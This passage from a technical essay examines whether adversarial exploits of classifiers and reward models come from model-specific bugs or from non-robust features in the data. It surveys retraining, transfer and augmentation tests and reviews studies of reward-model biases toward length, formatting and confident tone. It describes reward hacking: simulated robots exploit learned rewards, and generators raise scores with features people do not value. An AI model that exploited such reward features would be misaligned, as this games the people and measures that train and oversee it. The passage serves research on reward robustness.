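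He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these squares until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. Shifting each pixel by 0.01 then flipped its prediction on almost every test image. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to assign opposite labels to nearly identical squares, so its output had to change steeply over short distances. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. Engstrom and colleagues accept the example and note that standard networks stay robust on the squares if there is no label noise or overfitting.

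Preference data contain similar noise, since under the Bradley–Terry model people sometimes choose the lower-scoring output. A reward model trained long enough to memorise those choices might become steep in the same way, although the squares example shows this only for a classifier.

### The reply from the 2019 team

Engstrom and colleagues reply that they did not intend to claim that "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs." They argued that fixing bugs will not remove all adversarial vulnerability, because some of it comes from patterns that help classify unaltered images. They cite earlier proofs that overfitting to a finite sample can also cause it, and they call the squares a neat demonstration.

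They also count the first construction in their favour. Nakkiran built adversarial examples that would not transfer, and a new network trained on them learned nothing about the real task. They would expect this result if transfer and learning both depend on features. Both sides therefore accept that features and bugs exist, but the exchange did not settle how much each contributes to an ordinary attack.

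### Scoring ordinary attacks

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* addresses this question with a score for each altered image. For every network it attacked, the team trained four more with the same architecture and procedure but different random seeds, then averaged their predicted class probabilities. If $\tilde f(x)$ is this average for image $x$, the score is

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{\text{src}}),\, \tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\rho_{y_{\text{src}},\,y_{\text{adv}}}}.$$

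The numerator measures how far apart the ensemble's predictions for the original and altered images are, using the Jensen–Shannon distance between probability distributions. The denominator (a different $\rho$ from the bound on an attack) is the average of this distance over pairs of natural images, one from the original class and one from the class the attacked network now predicts. The division is necessary because a very confident ensemble gives large distances between any two classes. A score near 1 means that the ensemble's predictions for the altered cat differ from those for the original about as much as its predictions for a real dog would, and a score near 0 means that the alteration hardly changed its predictions.

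For example, suppose the ensemble classifies natural cats and natural dogs correctly with 98% probability. A change that lowers the probability of "cat" from 98% to 95% scores about 0.08. One that lowers it to 80% scores about 0.28, even though the ensemble still classifies the image as a cat. A cut-off of 0.10 therefore admits only changes that barely affect the ensemble's prediction.

The score assumes that networks differing only in their random initialization learn much the same features, so a change that affects none of them has not altered a feature. The team cites evidence that convolutional image classifiers do this, but warns that the assumption may fail where results vary a lot between training runs.

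They then ran PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and scored the successful attacks:

| Limit on each pixel value | Score below 0.10 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.01 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 51.4% | 23.1% | 66.5% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 32.3% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 10.4% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

At the smallest limit, most successful attacks look like bugs, though the classifier still gets two thirds of the images right. At 8/255, almost none do. The same happened on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, where the share below 0.10 fell from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255. An adversarially trained network needed larger changes for a similar drop, from 36.6% at 8/255 to 3.5% at 32/255. The team suggests that predictive features affect the loss most during training, so gradients tend to lead towards those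 features once the attack can make changes large enough to alter them.

Stronger attacks can still exploit bugs despite these figures, because every change available at 1/255 is also available at 8/255. The score measures whether features moved, so an image that exploits both a bug and a feature gets a high score. By analogy, training a generator would favour features because it puts no limit on the size of the change, but the experiment involved only classifiers and attacks on single images.

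### Sharp regions and SAM

The team also plotted the loss around some altered images, moving away from each in two random directions. Around the bugs, the attacked network's loss for the wrong class had a narrow, steep minimum. Around images that used features, it curved about as gently as around natural photographs.

An experiment with ordinary image augmentation supports the same conclusion. The team had trained its network with random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts. After the same kinds of random change, images altered by plain PGD kept their false label 95.1% of the time. Images made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them returned to their original label. The team built both sets at a limit of 16/255, where plain PGD would produce hardly any bugs, so these deliberately made bugs may differ from those that weak attacks produce.

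If bugs depend on sharpness, a training method that avoids sharp regions should reduce them. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights $w$ at which the loss stays low even after the worst small change $u$ to the weights:

$$\min_w\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert u\rVert \le \tau} L(w+u;\, x, y)\Big].$$

Adversarial training has the same form as sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) but changes the image instead of the weights. Networks trained with SAM resist weak attacks somewhat better than ordinary networks do, and earlier researchers had proposed that SAM, like adversarial training, leads a network to learn more robust features.

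The scores suggest a different reason. With SAM, the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.10 fell from 64.3% to 27.8% at 1/255, and from 39.6% to 16.2% at 3/255. On SVHN at 3/255 it fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. To test whether the features had also become harder to move, the team used the ensemble's gradients to search for the smallest change that would fool the network under study. The average length of this change was 0.38 for the ordinary network, 0.38 for the SAM network and 1.61 for the adversarially trained one. On SVHN the lengths were 0.65, 0.59 and 1.03. SAM removed many bugs but left the features as easy to move as before, which is a reason to ask what flattening a reward model removes.

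### Testing whether an exploit transfers

The simplest way to tell a bug from a feature is to try the exploit on a second model trained separately. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, an exploit that relies on a feature should usually work on the second model too, while one that relies on a bug should fail.

But transfer can occur without a brittle feature. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with a narrow last layer from different random seeds and measured how the directions for different classes overlapped. On CIFAR-10, the pattern of overlap was similar across seeds, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99. An attack that made a classifier label a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. In their artificial task, the attacks depended on the narrow layer, and none of 1,000 attempts succeeded once the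 layer had as many dimensions as there were classes.

Shared training data can cause the same confusion. Two networks trained on the same 10,000 squares must fit the same wrong labels and may become fragile in the same places. In an ensemble that varies only the seed, this fragility would look like a feature of the data. Training a second model on fresh data avoids this problem, and a model with a different architecture is less likely to share the overlaps.

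An exploit can also fail to transfer even though it uses a feature. *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) recorded whether a second network gave the right answer, the same wrong answer as the first, or a different wrong answer. When the second network was fooled, it usually made the same mistake as the first. But on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes, about 20% of single-step targeted attacks produced a different mistake, even between networks with the same architecture and initial weights. Waseda and colleagues explain that an altered photograph of a cat might contain brittle features of both dogs and frogs. The two networks then give different wrong answers if one relies more on the dog features and the other on the frog features.

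They suggest that such differences largely account for earlier attacks that fooled only one network, including Nakkiran's. This fits his low transfer rates, but it doesn't easily explain why new networks learned nothing from his images. If the images had contained brittle features of the target class, a network trained on them should have learned to use those features.

Architecture and the attack method also affect the result:

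- *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a task on which attacks do not transfer between linear and quadratic models, possibly because the two learn different features.
- *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that attacks on one called VGG-16 worked well on Inception-v2, while attacks on Inception-v2 worked poorly on VGG.
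- *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that transfer rates vary with the attack method, and that methods better at fooling the attacked network may transfer less.

Li and colleagues found poor transfer between networks trained by different methods. A held-out reward model trained from a different base network might therefore fail to reward an exploit because it never learned the feature, and an experimenter could mistake the feature for a bug.

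### Testing whether a new model learns from it

A more demanding test is to label the altered inputs with the answer the attack produced, train a new model on them, and measure its accuracy on unaltered data. If the new model does well, the alterations must carry information about the real task. For a reward model, the altered outputs would be labeled as preferred, and the new model would have to predict real human choices between unaltered outputs.

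Success can still mislead if the attack also slightly strengthens a visible, robust feature. The fixed-target design controls for this, but random labels do not. If superposition explains the result, as Gorton and Lewis suggest, the new model would still have learned something true about the data, but the brittleness would come from how networks store features rather than from any one pattern.

A failure is harder to interpret. The visible content may be easier to learn than the alterations, as in Nakkiran's PGD set with a limit on the change to each pixel, where the new network did better on the shifted labels than on the true ones. The attack may also have used too few kinds of feature for a network to learn the whole task. The result can depend on the kind of learner as well, since Li and colleagues found that brittle patterns useful to supervised classifiers were of little use to networks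 trained without labels. A pass does not show that most of the exploits were features, because the test gives one result for the whole set of altered inputs, and a new model could learn something from a set in which only a minority of images contain features.

### Testing whether it survives small random changes

A non-robust feature can survive small random changes even though an attacker can defeat it with a change of the same size. The attacker can put a change of length $\varepsilon$ entirely along the feature's direction, while a random change spreads over all $d$ directions and typically moves any one of them by only about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{d}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, $d$ is 3,072, so a random change of length 0.5 typically moves the feature by about 0.009. Small random changes can still disrupt a bug in a sharp region if the loss rises steeply in most directions around it.

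Crops, rotations and colour shifts are larger and more structured than random noise. Features survive them mainly because the network trained with the same changes and learned patterns that withstand them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* acknowledges that the test requires such training and depends heavily on how strong the changes are. A network trained without crops might lose a real feature when an image is cropped. Resizing alone can sharply reduce how often attacks transfer, according to *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, even though some of those attacks may not have been bugs.

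The opposite mistake, taking a bug for a feature, is likely with generators. Their training averages over many pictures, which tends to cancel any exploit that disappears when the picture changes slightly. The remaining exploits would then tend to survive random changes even if some of them are bugs.

### A matter of degree

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* predicts that bugs and features lie on a continuum, and its figures support this. At 1/255, the share of successful attacks that count as bugs is 23.1%, 51.4% or 64.3%, depending on whether the cut-off is 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. The paper also warns that even an attack aimed at bugs may use some features.

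For reward models, measuring how much of an exploit's score increase is specific to one model is more useful than classifying the exploit as either a bug or a feature. Suppose an exploit raises the attacked model's score by 6 and raises the average score of several models trained on fresh comparisons by 4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a given score difference corresponds to the same preference probability in every model, so about two thirds of the increase carries over. If the fresh models learned every feature that the attacked model did, a bug specific to the attacked model could explain at most the remaining third.

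## What a non-robust feature of preference data would be

Ilyas and colleagues defined features for images that each have one correct label. Preference data instead record which of two outputs a person chose, so the definitions need adjusting before they can be used to identify non-robust features in preference data. This section adapts them to pairs of outputs, and the adapted version does not appear in the 2019 paper.

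### Usefulness and robustness for pairs

Let $a$ and $b$ be two outputs for the same prompt, and let $s$ be $+1$ if the person preferred $a$ and $-1$ if the person preferred $b$. A feature $f$ turns a single output into a number, scaled so that the average of $(f(a)-f(b))^2$ over the data is 1. Its usefulness is

$$U(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,s\,(f(a) - f(b))\,\big],$$

the average amount by which the preferred output exceeds the rejected one. Swapping $a$ and $b$ changes both signs and leaves the result alone.

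For robust usefulness, let $V(a)$ be the set of permitted versions of $a$, including $a$ itself. Then

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{a' \in V(a),\; b' \in V(b)} s\,\big(f(a') - f(b')\big)\Big].$$

The adversary lowers the feature in the preferred output and raises it in the rejected one. A feature is useful but non-robust if $U$ is clearly above zero and $R$ is below zero.

Suppose that 70% of preferred replies and 50% of rejected ones have two spaces after each full stop, independently of each other. Set $f$ to 1 for double spacing and 0 otherwise. On average, $f$ is 0.2 higher for the preferred reply, and dividing by the typical difference of 0.71 gives a usefulness of 0.28. An adversary allowed to change the spacing can remove the double spaces from every preferred reply and add them to every rejected one, which gives a robust usefulness of $-1.41$.

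For a weighted sum of pixels, Goh's formula carries over with one change. If each picture may move by a distance of up to $\varepsilon$, the weights have length 1, and $t$ is the typical difference between the two pictures along that direction, then

$$R(f) = U(f) - \frac{2\varepsilon}{t}.$$

The factor of 2 appears because the adversary alters both pictures. Two pictures made for the same prompt are often more alike than two unrelated photographs, so $t$ can be small, which makes the feature fragile.

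Nakkiran's charge that the original definition is vacuous applies to pairs too, so this version also needs a retraining experiment to back it up.

### Which changes are permitted

The permitted changes are those that don't change a person's judgement. Researchers would normally use small pixel changes for images, and paraphrase or changes to punctuation or spacing for text. These are only substitutes for the real condition, which is that a person's judgement stays the same.

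*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies the 2019 idea to language reward models. It permits a change if the replies keep their substance and people would still prefer the same one. The second requirement is weak. If people value one reply at 5 and the other at 1, an edit that lowers the better reply to 3 doesn't change which one they prefer, even though they would mind the edit. A stricter condition is that a person shown the original and the edited reply side by side would choose each about half the time. This fits the idea of a change that doesn't matter, and an experimenter can check it.

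The paper's examples show why checking is necessary. In one, the question is when the Declaration of Independence was signed. The perturbation adds a warning to the end of the preferred answer, saying the reply may be harmful or misleading, and adds a sentence to the end of the other answer calling it helpful and safe. The facts in each answer stay the same, but a rater would see the warning and might believe it.

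*Preference Instability in Reward Models* also defines "unstable features", which differ from non-robust features as defined here. It calls a feature unstable if a given perturbation shifts the average absolute difference between the feature's values in the two replies by more than a threshold. A feature that goes from favouring the preferred reply by 0.4 to favouring the rejected one by 0.4 would count as stable, because the absolute difference is still 0.4. The paper handles such reversals separately, through signed shifts in individual replies. Its definition also doesn't require the feature to correlate with people's choices, so a feature could be unstable without ever having been useful.

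### Four ways to raise a score

A generator can raise its score by changing a non-robust feature, such as the double spacing above. The feature predicted choices in the data, but people are indifferent to the change.

A visible shortcut also predicts choices, but people can see it. Headings in a chatbot's replies would be a visible shortcut if careful answers tended to have headings and readers wanted only the care. Whether such a shortcut is also non-robust depends on which changes to a reply are permitted. Respacing or paraphrasing cannot add many headings, so headings stay robustly useful under those changes. If the permitted changes included any visible edit that left readers indifferent, headings would be non-robust too. The distinction is still useful because a developer can find headings by reading the outputs but would probably miss a spacing pattern.

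A bug raises the score through an accident of one model's weights, with no regularity in people's choices behind it.

The remaining possibility is a quality that people want, but only up to a point. Suppose that people value an amount $q$ of some quality at $6q - q^2$, which peaks at $q = 3$, and that the compared outputs have $q$ = 0, 1 and 2. People value these outputs at 0, 5 and 8, and a straight line fitted to those values rises by 4 for each unit of $q$. At $q = 6$ the line gives about 24, while people value the output at 0. The reward model is nearly right wherever it had data, and small changes to those outputs would not reveal a fault. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes how optimisation can lead to lengths and styles that were rare in the comparisons, where the reward model has to extrapolate.

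*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) describes a simulated robot that had to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth. Most of the recorded attempts approached from the front, and the reward model learned to favour a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth when it should have used the absolute distance. The two are equal until the spoon reaches the mouth, but then the signed distance keeps falling, so the robot could gain more reward by moving the spoon behind the patient's head.

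### Hard cases

Of the four cases below, only answer length comes from practice. Colour saturation, the generator's trace and the unnoticed texture are hypothetical, as are their numbers.

*From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a reward model may learn answer length as a useful predictor of preference. Longer answers might win because they contain more facts, or because raters take length as a sign of effort. One could test this by adding sentences with no new content and showing raters both versions. If they are indifferent, length only accompanied what they valued, and it is a visible shortcut. If they choose the padded version, length itself affects their choices, and the question is whether they would still choose it after reading closely. If they want detail, but only up to 300 words, length belongs with the qualities that people want up to a point. The answer could differ from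 prompt to prompt.

Colour saturation is a robust feature, even though a 1% rise is invisible and a 50% rise is garish, because the shift viewers cannot detect is small compared with ordinary differences between pictures. Suppose that saturation runs from 0 to 1, that two pictures for the same prompt typically differ by 0.2, and that viewers cannot detect a shift of 0.02. If the usefulness is 0.3, the formula for pairs gives a robust usefulness of $0.3 - 2 \times 0.02/0.2 = 0.1$, which is still positive. A generator that exploits saturation has to change the picture visibly. Saturation is a quality wanted up to a point if raters like strong colour, and a visible shortcut if strong colour merely came with better composition in the data.

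**A trace of the generator.** Suppose that every comparison pairs a picture from one generator with a picture from a weaker one, that the stronger generator wins 80% of the time, and that each generator leaves a faint, regular pattern in its pixels. The pattern has a usefulness of $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. If an invisible change can swap the two patterns, the robust usefulness is $-1$. This is the clearest non-robust feature of the four, but it reflects only how the dataset was assembled, not taste. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, compares the brittle features of classifiers with artefacts such as lens flares, which can help prediction although scientists usually treat them as obstacles. He argues that researchers need a theory to distinguish real inscrutable features from artefacts. In practice, "fresh comparisons from the same source" must include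 pictures from the same two generators when the feature belongs to a reward model. A second reward model trained on other generators' pictures would ignore the trace, and an experimenter could mistake the trace for a bug.

Suppose a fine grain makes raters choose a picture more often without their noticing it. Removing the grain changes their choices, so its removal is not a permitted change, and the grain does not count as non-robust. But if someone explained the effect to the raters, they might say they don't care about grain. "Changes that do not matter to a human" can mean changes that don't affect choices or changes that people would call unimportant on reflection, and the two readings would then classify the grain differently. The definitions above use the first reading, which is easier to measure. On that reading, the grain is most like a visible shortcut, except that nobody sees it,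 and human raters checking the pictures would favor it just as the reward model does.

### Whether people are blind to subtle changes

The texture case matters only if people sometimes respond to changes they don't notice. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar et al., 2018) tested this with 38 people. The researchers added a layer that imitates the blurring of the human eye to ten image classifiers, then altered pictures to fool all ten at once. Each session used one pair of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. A picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then ten random patterns covered it, and the participant pressed one of two buttons. The researchers removed pictures with large green lawns, which almost always showed dogs, so that participants could not use the lawn as a cue.

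The alterations moved each pixel value by up to 32 steps out of 255, which is noticeable on a screen. As a control, the team turned the same alteration upside down before adding it, which left the classifiers almost unaffected. Of the 35 people who saw cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals, and 22 were less accurate than on the control pictures. For spiders and snakes the counts were 19 and 16 out of 24, and for vegetables they were 21 and 23 out of 32. The team also showed pictures that belonged to neither class, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog", and participants chose the targeted class more than half the time in all three groups. When people had unlimited time, the alterations generally did not change what they saw.

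Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues reanalysed these data as the first experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (*Nature Communications*, 2023). The altered pictures raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control (95% interval), with a standardised effect of 0.66. When 50 other people classified cats and dogs without a time limit, the error rates were 13.5% and 8.9%, so the alterations may have hidden useful parts of the picture as well as suggesting the wrong animal.

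Their next three experiments had no time limit and more closely resemble how preference data is collected. Participants saw two versions of one picture and chose the one that looked more like a given class. The alterations ranged from 2 to 16 steps per pixel value.

| Versions shown | Participants | Choices in the predicted direction, above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One altered to look more like its own class, one less | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
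| One altered towards another class, one with that alteration mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Two versions altered towards two different classes | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

The experiment with two different target classes is the most convincing, because participants gave systematically different answers about the same pair depending on which class the question named, and a general dislike of distorted pictures cannot explain that. But at 2 steps, participants chose the predicted version only 52% of the time, while a classifier that was not used to make the alterations chose it 85.3% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, these are score differences of 0.08 and 1.76, so the classifier's is about 22 times as large. Some participants were probably not paying attention, which would pull their figure towards 50%, but Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor factor.

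Other researchers have disputed how much people and networks share. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can anticipate the labels machines give to a wide range of these images. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found the agreement weak and highly variable, and attributed what remained to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. In their own five experiments, agreement fell to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images and the available answers. Their criticism applies less to the 2023 results at 2 steps, where participants can see little to guess from, but it is a good reason not to generalise from one kind of adversarial image to another.

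The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether people will ignore it. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained classifiers to alter pictures, limiting the Euclidean length of each change to 30. Spread evenly over the 150,528 pixel values, that is about 0.08 each on a scale from 0 to 1. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal classes. About 90% of their answers no longer matched the original picture, and when the alteration was aimed at a particular class, they chose that class 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Alterations of the same size from an ordinary classifier had almost no effect on people. A bound on pixel changes can therefore admit changes that greatly affect what people see, so experimenters have to ask raters to find out whether a change is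 permitted.

None of these experiments asked people which picture they liked. Veerabadran and colleagues leave open whether similar alterations could make a face look more trustworthy, which would be closer to preference. People evidently respond to subtle patterns, but models are much more sensitive to them, so non-robust features are still possible. If a change moves human choices by 0.08 and the reward model's score by 1.76, the pattern has a real effect on people, but that effect justifies very little of the rise in score.

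### Causes and companions

Usefulness measures correlation, so it cannot show whether a feature causes a choice or only accompanies something that does. The generator's trace and the unnoticed texture could both have a usefulness of 0.6, even though the trace only accompanies better pictures and the texture causes people to choose a picture. If a generator adds more of the texture and changes nothing else, people choose its pictures more often, at least until the texture becomes ugly. Adding more of the trace in the same way does not make people choose them more often.

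A non-robust feature is by definition a companion, at least over the range of permitted changes. If those changes can reverse the feature without altering anyone's judgement, the feature wasn't influencing the judgement. A visible shortcut may be either a companion, as headings were in the example, or a cause that people would disown, such as padding that impresses a hurried reader.

Tien and colleagues could distinguish features that caused the preferences from features that only correlated with them because each task had a predefined true reward function, which they used to label the comparisons. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated tasks, then trained robots with the learned rewards.

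| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with learned reward | Robot's success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the failing robots above the successful ones, so the training algorithm had optimized those rewards as intended. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Joint angles and speeds were not part of the true reward, and performance improved greatly when the researchers removed these and other irrelevant quantities from the reward model's input. The experiment shows that high accuracy on held-out comparisons cannot rule out reliance on features that merely accompany the causes of a preference, because those comparisons still contain both. It isn't evidence of non-robust features,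 because the irrelevant quantities are few and easy to read off, unlike a faint pattern in pixels.

More data of the same kind would not help if the generator's trace and picture quality always occur together. A reward model needs comparisons in which one varies without the other, such as pairs of pictures from the same generator that differ only in quality. Tien and colleagues likewise recommend wider coverage and choosing which comparisons to ask people about.

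### What the three tests would show

The tests for classifiers also work for an exploited reward model, with small changes. To adapt the fixed-target retraining test, the experimenter can take pairs with a known human choice, alter each rejected output until the reward model prefers it, and record it as the winner. If the alterations are small, a new reward model trained on these pairs would predict the wrong choices if it relied on visible content, so it would indicate non-robust features if it still predicted real human choices. With outputs from an actual generator, the changes are usually too large for that control, and the experimenter would have to label each exploited output as preferred to an earlier output for the same prompt.

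The table assumes this second arrangement, and its entries are inferences from the definitions and the classifier experiments. The tests mainly separate bugs from the other three kinds. Telling those three apart requires showing people outputs with increasing amounts of the exploited property. People should be indifferent to small changes in a non-robust feature, notice a visible shortcut without valuing it, and prefer more of a wanted quality until there is too much of it.

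| What the generator exploits | Second reward model also gives a higher score | New model trained on the exploited outputs predicts real choices | Higher score survives small random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust feature | Usually, if the second model can learn the same feature | Better than chance | Often, especially if the reward model trained with such changes |
| Visible shortcut | Yes | Better than chance | Yes |
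| Bug | Rarely, unless the models share a weakness | About chance | Usually not, though training over many outputs favours bugs that do |
| Quality wanted up to a point | Yes within the range of the data, less certain beyond it | Better than chance within the range of the data | Yes |

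## Whether reward models rely on such features

Claims 1 and 2 are that preference data contain non-robust features and that reward models use them. To establish this for a particular feature, researchers have to show that it predicts people's choices in pairs held out of training, that people don't mind when it changes, and that changing it moves the reward model's score. The effect on the score is the easiest to check, because it takes only an edited output and a second run of the reward model, and most studies have concentrated on it.

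A change in a reward model's score after a harmless edit is weak evidence that the model relies on a predictive feature. Suppose a reward model scores the better of two replies 1 point above the other, and rewording both replies shifts the difference at random with a standard deviation of 1. The rewording will reverse the ranking in about 16% of such pairs, even if it changes no feature that predicts which reply is preferred. If the model ranked most pairs correctly beforehand, more of these reversals will introduce errors than correct them, so accuracy will fall.

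### Irrelevant inputs in simulated robots

In 2022, Tien and colleagues could check usefulness and relevance directly because a formula supplied the preferences in their robot tasks. In the reaching task, the true reward depended only on the distance from fingertip to target and on the effort of the joints. But high joint speeds were slightly more common in high-reward states, so the reward model learned to give slightly higher scores to faster movement. The trained robot then spun much faster than in the attempts used to train the reward model, and its speed was large enough for this small effect to produce a high score.

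The reaching robot's performance fell almost linearly as the team left in more irrelevant inputs. Removing them also slightly raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, so on balance they had not helped it predict preferences. The feeding robot did not improve in the same way, because its main error concerned the signed distance between spoon and mouth, and distance is part of the true reward.

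Noisy preferences made the robots perform worse, but this did not show in the reward models' accuracy. In one comparison, robots performed worse when trained with reward models that were right on 99.5% of validation pairs than with models that had less training data and were right on 98.5%. A larger network also matched the true reward more closely than a smaller one on the recorded attempts, but less closely on the states that robots reached when trained with the learned reward. No human raters took part, so these results do not establish whether human preference data contain irrelevant correlates.

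### Length, format and confidence

Length is the best-documented correlate of human preference. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), citing earlier work, states that longer replies are overrepresented among the chosen replies in preference datasets. Length is therefore a useful feature for predicting which reply people chose, but the correlation doesn't show whether they wanted the length itself.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether five language reward models respond to length when correctness stays fixed. For each problem in a set of school mathematics problems, they had a language model write a correct answer and an incorrect one of similar length, averaging 171 and 184 words. They then had the same model pad the correct answer to an average of 477 words. A reward model that scored answers only on correctness would rank the correct answer above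 the incorrect one equally often with or without the padding.

All five models showed a significant gap, but in different directions. The oldest, built on the DeBERTa network, performed at chance when the answers had similar lengths and usually chose the correct one when it was padded, so it was responding to the padding. Several newer models rejected correct answers more often when they were long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. This difference suggests that the weight on length depends on the training data, as claim 2 requires, although the models also differ in other ways.

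Expressions of doubt had a larger effect. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to a wrong answer stated with doubt. Human raters may share these preferences, particularly when they don't know the answer. The study measures the models against correctness, so it cannot show whether their preferences differ from raters'.

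Fein and colleagues could remove some of these effects with simple algebra. They averaged the network's last-layer activations for padded answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction $p$. They then replaced each activation $h$ with $h - (p^\top h)\,p$. If the score is a weighted sum $\eta^\top h$, this lowers it by

$$(\eta^\top p)(p^\top h),$$

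which is how strongly the score responds to the direction, multiplied by how much of the direction the reply contains. Removing the length direction narrowed the gap between padded and concise answers without lowering accuracy on the concise ones. The same method worked for expressions of doubt and for the order in which answers appear.

It did not work well for flattery of the user or for what the team calls model-style sensitivity, where a reward model scores a reply higher or lower depending on how closely the reply resembles a particular language model's writing. This sensitivity is the nearest equivalent in language to a trace of the generator. Fein and colleagues also cite earlier work in which reward models ranked replies from their own base model's family slightly higher. That preference may come from the base network and have no counterpart in the human comparisons. If so, other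 reward models built on the same base would share it.

Other work looks at smaller formatting features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks used for bold text, on the grounds that reward models are known or shown to exploit them. *Reward Bias Substitution* lists redundant whitespace among documented biases. Few readers would notice extra spaces, as with the earlier example of double spacing after full stops. Whitespace would count as a non-robust feature only if it also predicted which reply people chose.

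*BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test set, Arena-StyleConflict, of 1,000 pairs of unedited replies in which a person preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted reply. A reward model that fails on these pairs is following style against human judgement. Because the set contains only such conflicts, it cannot measure how well style predicts choices in general.

### Regressing scores on labelled features

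In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect of many features at once. They used 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, and tested a small OpenAssistant reward model before and after training on it. GPT-4 Turbo marked which of 19 features each dialogue had. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were targets that the dataset was meant to teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were "spoilers" that a model might learn by accident.

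They then fitted the scores with a linear regression,

$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_k \beta_k\, t_k + \text{error},$$

where $t_k$ is 1 if dialogue $t$ has feature $k$ and 0 otherwise. The constant $\alpha_i$ is specific to each pair, so the regression compares replies to the same prompt. The coefficient $\beta_k$, which the team calls the feature imprint, estimates how many points the feature adds to the score when the other labelled features stay the same.

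Training on the dataset raised the imprint of harmlessness from $-0.85$ to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. Eloquence still mattered after training, because 0.81 on the Bradley–Terry scale is enough to move a predicted preference from 50% to 69%. But the model had learned to favour eloquence from earlier datasets.

The trained reward model agreed with the human choice in 74% of pairs, up from 57% before training. Some of the remaining disagreement probably reflects noise in the human choices. In pairs the model got wrong both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice only 34% of the time, compared with 86% in pairs the model got right both times. In 73% of all pairs, GPT-4 Turbo's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness favoured neither reply. Finer differences in quality, other features or memorised answers could all have helped the reward model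 predict the human choice in those pairs. The study cannot separate these explanations because it measured agreement on the training data.

To test robustness, Revel and colleagues had another language model rewrite the tone of a random 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning. Among pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same, the reward model agreed with the human choice 71% of the time, three percentage points less than before. The sample had at most about 1,600 pairs, so the standard error is at least one percentage point. Of the features tracked, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. When the chosen reply became less positive, the odds that the reward model switched to the rejected one rose by a factor of 1.13.

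The effect is small, and readers may care about a warmer tone. The regression explains the model's scores, so it shows that the model relies on a feature, but not that the feature predicts human choices on new pairs. The labels are also coarse summaries of visible qualities, so they would probably not include a brittle pattern of word choice.

### Rewording both replies

Edits that change more of the wording can affect such patterns. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model must prefer the better of two replies. Some edits follow a template, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate ordinary noise, such as typing errors, paraphrases or translation into Spanish and back. They tested ten leading reward models and found large drops in accuracy in models of every size. Among the seven models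 that output a score directly, the one with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 edits.

Most of the edits make the same change to both replies, so a general dislike of odd punctuation, for example, should not change the ranking. This makes the test milder than the definition of robust usefulness, in which an adversary lowers a feature in the preferred reply and raises it in the other. A few edits are closer to that adversary, such as one that adds the comment "# bad" to each line of the better program and "# good" to each line of the worse one.

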